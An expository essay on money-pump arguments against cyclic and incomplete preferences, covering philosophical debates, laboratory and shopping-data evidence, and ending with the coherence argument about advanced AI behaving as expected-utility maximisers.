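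This proof does not cover the undecided candidate, because he prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. Suppose he chooses C over A, and the dean then offers him only a swap to B for a penny. Under the rule, he must keep C because B is worse than the A he turned down, but he prefers B to C even at that price. He could have avoided this conflict by looking ahead and choosing A, so it does not cost him money, but he cannot rely on Thornley's guarantee for agents with transitive strict preferences.

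Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a similar rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, that does not require transitivity. Petersen was responding to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that gaps lead agents to make choices that leave them worse off than necessary. Under the rule, the agent first discards every plan whose outcome it likes less than that of another available plan, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one, and may follow any plan that remains. At later choices it does the same, but also avoids plans that were worse than another acceptable plan when both were available.

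In the penny pump, the undecided candidate can end with A for free, C, B for a penny, or A for two pennies. He discards B for a penny and A for two pennies because both are worse than free A. He discards C because he prefers B for a penny, even though he has discarded that too, so only free A remains. The rule therefore protects him without requiring him to act against any of his preferences.

Petersen proves that if agents whose preferences obey Strong Acyclicity follow this rule, no pump can force them to accept a sure loss. They also never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain when their preferences leave the choice open. For agents that use backward induction, the result holds even when chance affects the outcomes. At each tie, such an agent considers separately what would follow from each way of breaking it, then picks the plan that looks best from the start. Petersen shows that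 this procedure is not enough without his extra restriction on plans that were worse earlier.

Petersen argues that an agent following such a rule still has incomplete preferences, even if it acts as though they were complete. Once the candidate has given up A for C, he will refuse A−, just as he would if he had preferred C all along. To conclude that his preferences are complete, Petersen argues, is to confuse what he happened to choose with what he was permitted to choose. Petersen gives the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have walked towards the water. He also proves that some gaps in the agent's preferences always remain, however many choices it makes, even if it comes across options it had not foreseen.

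Gustafsson argues against policies of this kind. Suppose the candidate plans to keep A, and the dean makes the last offer in the Precaution Money Pump, which is to swap A for C−. The candidate has no preference between the two. He had planned not to take C− only because he could have had C, which is no longer available. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational about changing the plan and taking C−. Taking it would make the earlier refusal of C look foolish, but that does not make the present choice a mistake.

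This is a good objection to the claim that rationality *requires* the candidate to follow the rule. Anyone who makes that claim must reject Decision-Tree Separability, since taking C− would be irrational only because of an offer that has passed. But the candidate could make the weaker claim that he follows the rule and can predict that he will. Gustafsson agrees that an agent can keep to a plan in this way without violating separability, as long as it does not prefer to deviate.

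The dispute is then over whether such a candidate should pay the first $20. Gustafsson says he should, because the argument for caution makes no assumption about what the agent expects to do. To refuse, the candidate has to reject that argument, most naturally by rejecting Rational Decomposition, as Rabinowicz did. The candidate seems to have the better case, because he knows he will not pay $40 and will not take C−, so the $20 would protect him only from mistakes he is certain he won't make. A candidate with cyclic preferences who pays $20 in the Upfront Money Pump at least avoids an outcome that his own preferences would otherwise lead him to.

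If the argument for completeness fails, Gustafsson loses his case against the undecided candidate, but not his case against the others. His arguments for Strong Acyclicity do not assume completeness, so an agent with gaps in his preferences may still be open to the three tickets because of intransitive preferences elsewhere. As Petersen notes, preferences that obey Strong Acyclicity can always be extended to a complete and transitive ranking without giving any of them up. To reach such a ranking, the undecided candidate would only have to decide that he prefers A to C, while the indifferent candidate and the coffee drinker would each have to revise a comparison they have already made.

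## Whether being exploitable shows that a preference is irrational

Suppose the Upfront Money Pump works, and the candidate with cyclic preferences pays the dean $20 for a contract he already has. We still need an argument that this loss shows his preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz thinks that agents with cyclic preferences are exploitable even if they look ahead, but doubts that this makes the preferences irrational.

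### Two linking principles

Gustafsson uses two principles to connect exploitability with irrational preferences. According to the *Principle of Unexploitability*, it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could keep for free. If an agent knows which offers are coming and could keep X by refusing them all, it should not follow a plan that leaves it with a slightly worse version of X. According to the *Principle of Preferential Invulnerability*, preferences are irrational in every situation if there is any possible situation in which they would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality.

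The argument needs both principles. Given what the candidate would do later, he can expect a better outcome if he pays the $20 than if he refuses, but paying breaks the first principle. Under the second principle, the fault lies in his preferences, and the same preferences are irrational even in someone who has never been offered such a deal.

Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may think it unlikely that anyone will ever try to exploit it in this way. Gustafsson replies that there is no "rational luck". Suppose two candidates have the same cyclic preferences, but only one works for a scheming dean. It would be strange to call that candidate irrational and the other rational, since they differ only in their employers.

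This is different from the practical claim that cyclic preferences are costly. Supporting that claim would require estimates of how often exploiters appear, how much they take, and how hard it would be to remove the cycle. Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects or that acyclic ones are useful, so Derek Parfit's point that cyclic preferences might sometimes do a person good is no objection to his argument.

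The second principle also counts a loss against a preference only if the loss comes from the agent's own choices. A billionaire could fine everyone whose preferences are transitive, but the people fined would not have violated any requirement of rationality.

### Bets on an urn

The Principle of Unexploitability also counts against preferences that many people consider reasonable. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather have a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn than one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn. They would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. In both cases they prefer the bet whose odds they know.

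In Gustafsson's pump for these preferences, a woman has a free ticket that depends on a coin toss. After heads, she wins $100 if the ball is red or yellow, and after tails, she wins if it is black. An exploiter asks her to pay $1 to keep the ticket. If she refuses, he will wait for the toss and then offer to swap her bet for another if she pays $2. The new bet will be on black or yellow after heads, and on red after tails. She would accept either swap, assuming she prefers the known odds by more than $2.

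Before the toss, her ticket gives her an even chance of $100, however many balls are black. If she makes the swaps, she also has an even chance. She is therefore choosing between an even chance of $100 less $1 and the same chance less $2, so she pays $1 for the ticket she already had.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026) give a simpler and more general argument against this dislike of unknown odds, which does not assume that rational agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice. But the pump shows only that the preferences conflict with the Principle of Unexploitability. Someone who still finds the preferences reasonable could conclude that the principle is wrong, so it matters how good the reasons for the preferences are.

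### Well-grounded attitudes that lead to a loss

Rabinowicz doubts that being exploitable shows a preference is irrational. He thinks we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its consequences, and cyclic preferences can have impressive grounds. He describes a hundred options that an agent compares in a hundred respects. Each option after the first is better than the one before it in ninety-nine respects, and the first is better than the last in ninety-nine. An agent that always prefers the option that is better in the overwhelming majority of respects will have cyclic preferences.

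He compares such preferences with beliefs that violate the *Principle of Reflection*. Under this principle, if you suppose you will later believe something to a certain degree, you should, on that supposition, believe it to the same degree now. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1984 that anyone who violates it is open to a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Yet violating it can be sensible. If you expect someone to brainwash you into doubting a well-supported claim, that gives you no reason to doubt it now.

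Suppose the candidate thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the dean will trick him into being only 50 percent confident of a pay rise next year. He also thinks that, if this happened, the rise would still be 75 percent likely, because the trick would not be evidence against it. Using Rabinowicz's figures, a bookmaker offers him three bets:

1. Today, he can pay $1 for a bet that returns $5 if the dean tricks him.
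2. Today, he can pay $15 for a bet that returns $20 if the rise comes. He gets his $15 back if the dean doesn't trick him.
3. If the dean does trick him, he can then take $10 and agree to pay $20 if the rise comes.

Each bet is fair by the candidate's beliefs at the time he takes it. If he takes all of them, he loses $1 whatever happens.

| What happens | Bet 1 | Bets 2 and 3 together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
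| The dean doesn't trick him | Loses $1 | No gain or loss | Loses $1 |
| The dean tricks him | Gains $4 | Lose $5 | Loses $1 |

Refusing the first two bets may not let him escape. Suppose he knows that the bookmaker will offer the third whatever he does today, and will add a few cents to each bet he takes. He can predict that he would accept the third bet if the dean tricked him. Refusing the first two would not prevent that, and the extra cents make those two slightly better than fair. So if he uses backward induction, he takes every bet he is offered and loses almost $1, though refusing them all would have cost him nothing.

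The candidate's present beliefs still seem reasonable. Rabinowicz concludes that being exploitable does not by itself prove that an agent is irrational, and that this may also be true when the agent has cyclic preferences.

He acknowledges that the candidate in the betting example expects his judgement to get worse, while someone with cyclic preferences expects them to stay the same. This weakens the comparison, because the loss from the bets does point to a fault, namely that the candidate later loses confidence without evidence. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) gives some support to this diagnosis. It argues that the case against violating Reflection depends on dubious assumptions that the agent is infallible. Without those assumptions, a person who violates Reflection faces no sure loss if he revises his beliefs by *conditionalization*, the standard rule for responding to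 new evidence, but someone who uses a different rule does face one. The candidate is not following the standard rule if he lets the dean trick him.

In the Upfront Money Pump, no such change explains the loss. Someone who thinks the candidate's cyclic preferences are rational must accept that he can be fully rational throughout and still knowingly pay for what he already had. Rabinowicz is willing to allow this, but his comparison does not establish it.

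### Cycles that nobody could offer

The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability applies only to possible situations. If nobody could offer an agent with cyclic preferences the options in the order a money pump requires, the pump gives no reason to think those preferences are irrational.

Broome's traveller, who compares home, Rome and mountaineering, seems to have such a cycle, because one of his options is staying at home when the only alternative is Rome, and nobody could offer him a choice between that option and mountaineering. Gustafsson calls a set of preferences *practical* if an agent could face a choice between each pair of options it compares, so the traveller's preferences are not practical.

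Gustafsson's solution, again, is to redescribe the outcome as staying at home without being a coward, which somebody could offer. But if the traveller insisted that he really cared which alternative he had turned down, no money pump could exploit his preferences. Gustafsson would then need another argument that caring about this is irrational.

He also considers the Mere-Addition Paradox, where the preferences cycle among three possible populations. Two of these populations include the same additional people. On one view of personal identity, those people could not have come into existence through any other chain of causes. Each series of choices in the pump would then create different people, so no single pump could include both populations.

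Gustafsson rejects this view because he thinks what is essential to a person should not depend on the direction of time. Hardly anyone believes that a person could have died in only one way, so we should not believe that a person could have come into existence in only one way. The comparison between birth and death is debatable, but the objection depends on an extreme view, because if a person only had to come from a particular egg and sperm, the same person could exist after different series of choices.

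### An endless series of pay rises

Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers seems able to trap even someone with ordinary preferences. Suppose the dean offers the candidate infinitely many $1 rises on contract A, one after another, with each offer taking half as long as the one before so that the series can finish. The candidate can stop at any point and keep the money, but if he accepts every offer, he has to give back all the rises and pay $20.

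He prefers more money to less, so it may seem that he should accept each rise. He would then end up with A−, although he could have kept A. If ending up with A− in this way makes preferences irrational, then it is irrational to prefer more money to less.

Gustafsson replies with a proof by contradiction. Suppose that rationality required the candidate to accept every rise. He could predict at the first offer that accepting it would lead to A−. Since he prefers A, he should refuse, which contradicts the supposition. So rationality can't require him to accept every rise. To show that it can't permit this either, Gustafsson adds a rule of caution that an agent should not make a move that could rationally lead to something worse than anything the other move could rationally lead to.

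This does not mean that the candidate should always leave such a series at the first opportunity. If the dean began by offering to go away for $10, a candidate who followed that rule would pay $10 to keep A.

Gustafsson only sketches what the candidate should do, which is to act on a reason that he would still find convincing later. One such reason is "I won't pay for what I can keep for free." He couldn't rely on a plan to stop after 1,000 rises, because nothing would be special about the thousandth rise when he reached it, and he could have another dollar by continuing. So he refuses to pay the $10, turns down all the rises, and keeps A.

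But a colleague who stopped arbitrarily after 1,000 rises would be $1,000 better off. Gustafsson accepts that the candidate misses a sure gain, but points out that some missed gain is unavoidable here, because the candidate could have had more wherever he stopped. He therefore says that missing a sure gain, unlike being exploitable, is not a sign of irrationality.

This answers the objection, but it puts a lot of weight on what the agent had at the start. Suppose one candidate gets A when he could have had A plus $20, and another pays $20 for A when he could have kept it for free. Both have missed out on $20, but the second has also given an exploiter something for nothing, which Gustafsson considers a separate worry. A critic can reasonably ask why that should affect whether the agent's preferences are rational if the shortfall is the same.

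Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, examine whether exploitability can support the standard rules of consistency. They define invulnerability to money pumps formally and add a requirement that they call maximal opportunism. They show that behaviour can satisfy both and still violate all of the standard consistency assumptions. With two further conditions, maximal opportunism implies that an agent chooses according to a single ordering of the options and obeys the *sure-thing principle*, a relative of the independence axiom. Gustafsson's argument also needs further premises, such as Decision-Tree Separability, so a critic can accept that exploitation is bad and still reject the argument by rejecting those premises.

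### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, describes a man whose cyclic preferences cause him trouble even though no one exploits him. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can stay at his current setting or move up one and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently move down. The steps are so small that he cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings.

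The self-torturer can feel the difference between settings that are far apart. Once a week he can try any of them before returning to his own (The Varsity, *What's a self-torturer to do*, 2009), so he knows that the highest setting is excruciating. If he reached it, after more than nineteen years, he would gladly give back all $10 million to return to 0.

The self-torturer in Warren Quinn's puzzle wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, because each step brings him $10,000 and no increase in pain that he can notice. But he prefers 0 to 1,000. If he acts on each preference as it comes up, he will end with a life he thinks is much worse than the one he started with. He understands this from the beginning, and he doesn't lack the willpower to stop.

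An exploiter could use the Upfront Money Pump on the man by asking for a small fee to leave him at setting 0. If the man refused, the exploiter would offer him setting 1,000 with its $10 million, then 999 with its money, and so on down to 1. As in any long cycle, the man can predict that he would take the first offer, so he would pay the fee to avoid 1,000.

Quinn thought that most of us are like the self-torturer "in one way or another" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013). Rabinowicz discusses a similar case, in which people take a short cut across a lawn. Each crossing saves time and does no visible damage, but enough crossings ruin the grass.

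Quinn advises choosing a reasonable stopping point at the start and keeping to it. The man might decide on setting 15. When he got there, he would prefer 16, but he would already have taken that into account when he made the plan, so Quinn thinks he should still follow it.

This is resolute choice, which Gustafsson objects to because the reasons for a plan may no longer apply when it is time to carry it out. That objection is weaker here than at the last offer of the Upfront Money Pump, where the candidate chooses between A and C and faces no more offers. At setting 15, the self-torturer still has 985 steps ahead of him, so his original reason for stopping, to avoid sliding towards 1,000, still applies. If he breaks the plan now, he has reason to expect that he will do the same next week.

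Gustafsson regards the self-torturer's preferences as irrational because they are cyclic. The man may also be wrong to think that no single step makes him feel worse. In discussing the coffee drinker, Gustafsson notes that two cups can taste the same and still differ in how they compare with a third. Similarly, the self-torturer may find that setting 500 feels the same as setting 480, while 501 feels slightly worse than 480. He could check this in his weekly experiments. If he found such differences, he might decide that avoiding some of the steps was worth more than $10,000, and his preferences would no longer be cyclic.

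Duncan MacIntosh defends the preferences more boldly in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010). He argues that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose according to them. He also accepts that a self-torturer who really had such preferences should go all the way to setting 1,000. His position is consistent, but most people would want a theory of rational choice to help the man avoid that outcome.

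### Whether betterness itself can cycle

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin defend cycles without relying on anyone's preferences. They argue that the relation "all things considered better than" may itself fail to be transitive. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox*, quotes an example from Rachels with twenty-six outcomes, labelled A to Z. The table uses numbers instead, to avoid confusion with the contracts.

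| Outcome | Duration | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | Excruciating agony |
| 2 | 100 years | Slightly less intense |
| 3 | 10,000 years | Slightly less intense again |
| … | 100 times longer at each step | Slightly less intense at each step |
| 26 | 10⁵⁰ years | Mild |

Each outcome seems better than the next, because making the pain slightly milder doesn't make up for having a hundred times as much of it. Yet Outcome 26 seems better than Outcome 1, since many people think no amount of mild pain is as bad as a year of agony. If all these judgements are true, betterness is cyclic.

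Temkin explains how this could happen with what he calls the *Essentially Comparative View*, on which the considerations that determine how good an outcome is can change with what we compare it to. On the rival *Internal Aspects View*, an outcome's value depends only on its own features. In *Reply to Horta* (Temkin 2014), he agrees that on either view, if one outcome is better than another, the second is not also better than the first, so a cycle needs at least three outcomes. Ingmar Persson argued that betterness could fail to be transitive even on an internal view. Temkin answers in *Reply to Persson* that Persson's version of the internal view loses many of the features of practical reasoning that attract people to that view.

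A money pump can't directly refute a claim about which outcomes are better. It could do so indirectly if rationality always allowed us to prefer the better outcome, because cyclic betterness would then allow cyclic preferences, which Gustafsson's principles forbid. But Temkin and Rachels can reverse this argument. If Outcome 1 really is better than Outcome 2, and so on through the cycle, a person who always preferred the better outcome would have made no mistake about value. Temkin and Rachels could then say that exploitable preferences are sometimes rational.

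Alex Voorhoeve challenges the judgements more directly, arguing in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* that they are unreliable because they come from a mental shortcut, *similarity-based decision-making*. When two options are similar in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by the other. They therefore compare neighbouring outcomes by duration, since the levels of pain are similar, but compare the first and last by pain, since those levels are very different. The job candidate does much the same when he ignores a $500 difference in salary but not a $1,000 one. A mistake is also likely because nobody can imagine mild pain lasting 10⁵⁰ years, which is nearly 10⁴⁰ times the present age of the universe.

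This explanation is plausible, but neither it nor the money pump shows which judgement is false. The job candidate can easily remove his cycle by deciding that each step in rank is worth $600 to him. He will then prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, having changed his mind only about the last pair. Someone who gives up a judgement in Rachels's example has to accept either that a year of agony is better than an enormous amount of mild pain, or that somewhere in the series a slight reduction in pain outweighs making it last a hundred times longer.

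The money pump gives the candidate a strong reason to revise his preferences, because he has little to lose by doing so. Defenders of the other cycles can treat it as a reason to plan carefully, as Quinn recommends, while they look for the mistaken comparison. But if they still believe after careful thought that every comparison is correct, Gustafsson's two principles are unlikely to persuade them, because they will find it easier to doubt one of them than to accept either conclusion about the pain.

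## Whether people with cyclic choices lose money in practice

Gustafsson's argument requires only one possible situation in which an agent with cyclic preferences pays for what it already had. Real people lose money this way only if their preferences are cyclic and they keep trading long enough for somebody to profit.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce cyclic choices in the laboratory. He used five gambles that each paid a prize or nothing.

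| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 2 | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 3 | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 4 | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 5 | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so they could hardly see the difference in chance between neighbouring gambles. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. The job candidate treats rank and salary in the same way.

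Tversky ran a preliminary session with eighteen Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices leaned in the direction he predicted. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Since people often choose differently when they face the same pair again, Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had intransitive preferences, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them.

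The first participant chose Gamble 1 over 2 on 15 of 20 occasions, 2 over 3 on 17, 3 over 4 on 16, and 4 over 5 on 17. But they also chose 5 over 1 on 17 occasions.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected people who seemed likely to be intransitive, 15 out of 36. About 31 percent of the triples of applicants produced intransitive choices, compared with the 20 percent he would have expected from people with transitive preferences who sometimes chose inconsistently. None of the 15 had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and one said on seeing the record, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

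Tversky never offered anyone a series of paid trades, so these experiments don't show that people with such preferences lose money. He also suggests that cycles may rarely matter outside the laboratory. Someone who has chosen Y over X and then Z over Y is usually committed to Z, and may never compare it with X, which a money pump requires.

Tversky gives the example of a man who plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering, a radio, power brakes and other extras, because each seems cheap compared with the car, and the bill reaches $2,593. He may then prefer the simplest car after all. The dealer has sold him $504 of extras he doesn't think are worth the money, but he still has them. For this to be a money pump, the dealer would have to charge him again to take them back.

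### Cycles or changing preferences

Tversky's results might also come from people whose preferences change but never cycle. Suppose that each day the job candidate has one of three equally likely rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. He will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. By Tversky's standard his preferences are cyclic, even though they are transitive every day. The cycle comes from combining his choices across days, as it comes from combining voters' rankings in Condorcet's paradox.

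Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, tested whether changing preferences of this kind could explain the data. Any transitive ranking must disagree with at least one step of a cycle. Tversky's first participant faced each step of a five-step cycle 20 times. If this person's rankings had always been transitive, they would on average have chosen in the direction of the cycle at most 80 times out of 100. They did so 82 times, and chance could easily explain the difference.

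Regenwetter and colleagues applied a full statistical test to all eight participants. Six had choice rates outside the limits, but only one of these violations was statistically significant. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that Tversky used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of his violations was significant with the right one. One significant result among eight people is weak evidence of intransitivity, because Tversky picked those eight out of 18 for their apparent intransitivity.

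Not everyone accepts this. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian methods to compare several models and found support for Tversky's view. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out the possibility that people's rankings change but are always transitive.

They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used his gambles, with prizes raised to match 2007 prices, and added a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student again chose 20 times between every pair. This gave 54 sets of choices, one for each student and type of gamble. Only two differed significantly from what a student whose rankings changed but were always transitive could produce, and both came from the same student. A test at the 5 percent level would produce two or three such results by chance. In simulations of 1,000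 other patterns of choice, the test rejected the transitive explanation about 77 percent of the time, so it was reasonably sensitive.

Other attempts to replicate Tversky have had mixed results. Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported him but later work cast doubt on the evidence. *Risky decision making* notes that recent studies did not reproduce his pattern.

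However, these results don't prove that people's preferences are transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues admit that a model in which people switch between intransitive preferences might fit the same data. One of Tversky's participants described choosing by prize when the gambles were similar and by probability when they were very different. Applied consistently, that rule produces a cycle.

The evidence for cycles is stronger with other gambles. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on the same principle as the three dice in the first section, where each die is likely to beat the next. They found that a cycle can be the most common pattern of preference over such lotteries, even after considering noisy but transitive choice as an explanation. So some people probably do have cyclic preferences, but an experimenter has to choose the options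 carefully to find them. When Tversky tried three sets of his own type of gamble on 36 new students, 13 met his test for a likely cycle with the original set, but only six did when he widened the gaps between the probabilities.

The dean could make money from either kind of candidate. A candidate whose ranking changes at random from day to day will accept each swap in the cycle with a probability of two-thirds. If the dean came back each day and repeated any offer the candidate had refused, he would need four or five offers on average to sell all three swaps and collect $60. But the candidate's loss would not show that his preferences had ever been cyclic.

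### Trading against inconsistent prices

Experimenters have found a more reliable inconsistency by asking people to price gambles as well as choose between them. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) describes three experiments that paired a bet that was likely to win with a bet that offered a larger prize. People who chose the likelier bet often put a higher price on the other one, a result psychologists call a *preference reversal*. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, which they don't do when they choose between two bets.

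A preference reversal gives an exploiter a cycle to work with, because the prices link each bet to an amount of money. Suppose a woman values the bet with the large prize at 550 points and the likelier bet at 400 points, but would choose the likelier bet if offered both. An experimenter could then make three trades with her:

1. Sell her the bet with the large prize for 550 points.
2. Let her swap it for the likelier bet, which she prefers.
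3. Buy the likelier bet back for 400 points.

She again has neither bet, and she has lost 150 points.

Pointing out the contradiction may not be enough to remove it. In one early interview, a participant gave these same two prices and still preferred the likelier bet. The experimenter pushed the participant hard to lower the price on the other bet, but they thought changing it would be wrong under the rules of the game.

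Losing money may do more to persuade people to abandon cyclic choices. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien (1985), Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990), and Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren (2003) all tried to money-pump people with preference reversals in the laboratory. Chu and Chu report in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* that the reversals subsided in simpler, more market-like settings.

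Bidding in an ordinary auction can have a similar effect, without anyone trying to exploit the participants. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the bet is worth to them. Reversals still appear in the first round, even when participants bid real money and see the result immediately. After five rounds, most bids agree with the same people's choices. People who set prices individually start with similar reversals but do not improve as much by the fifth round. Watching the lotteries played out beforehand can also remove most of the reversals.

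These results suggest that people can lose money through a preference reversal, but many would stop after a few rounds. They don't show that every cycle would disappear as quickly. Someone who overprices a bet can correct the price without changing any strong opinion about the bet, but the job candidate would have to give up one of three comparisons that he has good reasons for.

### The money pump index

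Economists also look for inconsistency in what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less, economists take this as evidence that the shopper prefers the first, and call it a *revealed preference*. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* rules out any chain of such preferences that leads back to its start and includes at least one strict preference.

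A shopper either satisfies this axiom or doesn't, so the axiom can't distinguish a small slip from a serious inconsistency. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) therefore proposed measuring a violation by the share of the shopper's spending that an *arbitrageur*, a trader who profits from price differences, could extract. In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) gives an example with three goods. Here, the example's amounts are in dollars and each observation is a week.

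| Week | Prices of the three goods | Basket bought | Spending | Cost of the other week's basket | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2, $1, $4 | 1, 1, 2 | $11 | $8 | $3 |
| 2 | $2, $3, $1 | 1, 2, 1 | $9 | $7 | $2 |

In the first week, the shopper spent $11 when the second week's basket would have cost $8, which suggests she valued the first basket at least $3 more than the second. In the second week, she spent $9 when the first basket would have cost $7, so she seems to have valued the second basket at least $2 more than the first.

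An arbitrageur could buy the two baskets for $8 and $7, each at the prices of the week when she did not choose it, and sell them to her for the $11 and $9 she actually paid. His profit would be $5 on sales of $20, so the money pump index for this cycle is 5/20, or 25 percent.

The general formula adds up the surpluses round the cycle and divides by the total spending:

Index = Σ *p*ₖ · (*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₊₁) / Σ *p*ₖ · *x*ₖ

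Here *x*ₖ is the basket the shopper bought at prices *p*ₖ, and the first basket follows the last. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) defends the general approach and explains in what senses the amount of money someone could pump from a consumer is a useful measure of how far the consumer departs from maximizing utility.

### What the index finds in shopping data

Echenique and colleagues used checkout records for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods to reduce the distortion from stocking up. Of these households, 396 violated the axiom at least once, but the violations were mostly small. The index averaged about 6 percent of food spending, or $12.80 for a household that spent the average of $213 a month.

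Even this may overstate the inconsistency. The records contained shelf prices but not all the coupons available to shoppers, so a purchase could look inconsistent because the recorded price was wrong. Echenique and colleagues tested whether errors about as large as the variation in coupon discounts could explain the violations, and could not reject this explanation for any violation. They acknowledge that their test rejects it less often than it should. But the share of significant violations reached about 5 percent only when they assumed errors a fifth as large.

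They also found larger violations among older, poorer and less educated households. The number of violators is hard to interpret by itself. When they simulated households that spent their money at random, only three or four out of 494 violated the axiom, far fewer than in the real data. A household can therefore pass the test without having consistent preferences.

The average index is also hard to calculate for a household with many cycles. Twenty-six periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with two, three or four baskets. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proposed using a household's largest and smallest index instead, because a computer can find these quickly. In Kader's results for the same households, the smallest averages 3.4 percent and the largest 9.4 percent.

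Kader estimates the average over cycles of every length by sampling. For each household, a computer puts the 26 periods in a random order, then forms cycles by joining the ends of every run of consecutive periods in that order and by pairing periods that are further apart. Each order gives 625 cycles. Short cycles turn up more often than long ones, so Kader gives them less weight. As the number of random orders grows, the estimate approaches the exact average.

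The new estimate averages 6.07 percent across the households, compared with 6.10 percent from the short cycles alone. Leaving out the longer cycles made almost no difference to the earlier result, though it might matter more in data with more periods.

### Losses that nobody collected

The 6 percent is money that an arbitrageur could have taken from these households under ideal conditions, but nobody did. Echenique and colleagues call the arbitrageur "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real arbitrageurs would drive inconsistent consumers out of a market.

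Kader's example shows how difficult the trades could be. The arbitrageur can make $1 by buying the second basket for $8 in the first week, storing it, and selling it for $9 in the second. To make the other $4, he has to sell the first basket for $11 at first-week prices and buy it for $7 at second-week prices. He would need the first week's prices to return, or some way to sell the basket before buying it. He would also have to know what the shopper was going to buy and persuade her to buy it from him.

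This matters to anyone who expects inconsistent people to lose their money or learn to be consistent, because that requires somebody to trade with them. It doesn't weaken Gustafsson's argument. Tversky doubted that his participants were irrational, since comparing complicated options one feature at a time saves effort and usually gives a good enough answer. He thought that people who use such shortcuts assume the world is not designed to take advantage of them, whereas he had designed his gambles to exploit the shortcuts.

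## The argument from money pumps to predictions about advanced AI

People can often keep cyclic preferences because hardly anyone tries to exploit them. Several writers on AI expect that very capable machines will not have such preferences. They argue that a machine that is good at achieving its goals will avoid exploitation, and that it can do this only if its preferences fit expected utility theory. If they are right, we can predict some of its behavior before anyone builds it.

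The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the argument. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. For example, a system that can improve itself will tend to represent its goals as a utility function and to act roughly as economists expect a rational agent to. According to the text of his talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), this is because an agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility is open to exploitation. He defines exploitation as losing resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values. His simplest example is a circular preference.

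Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, develops the argument in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In his example, someone with cyclic preferences among pizza toppings makes a single payment of a penny and ends up with the original slice. Yudkowsky calls this a *dominated strategy*, because another strategy would have done strictly better. He adds that nobody has to gain from the loss, since the penny can stand for wasted time. In an example from Omohundro, a person prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so spends a lot of time riding taxis between them.

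The philosopher Adam Bales has reconstructed the argument as three claims:

- **Exploitability:** for each axiom of expected utility theory, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that guarantees a loss.
- **Avoidance:** advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
- **Informativeness:** knowing that an AI system behaves as if it maximises expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

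None of this requires the machine to contain or calculate with a utility function. Bales treats preferences as dispositions to choose and asks only whether the theory would describe the machine's behaviour. He rejects all three claims as they stand, but his objection to the claim about exploitability concerns continuity, the axiom about very small probabilities. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a bad outcome, which is odd but not a guaranteed loss. He accepts that there are exploitability arguments for transitivity, so for cyclic preferences the other two claims matter more.

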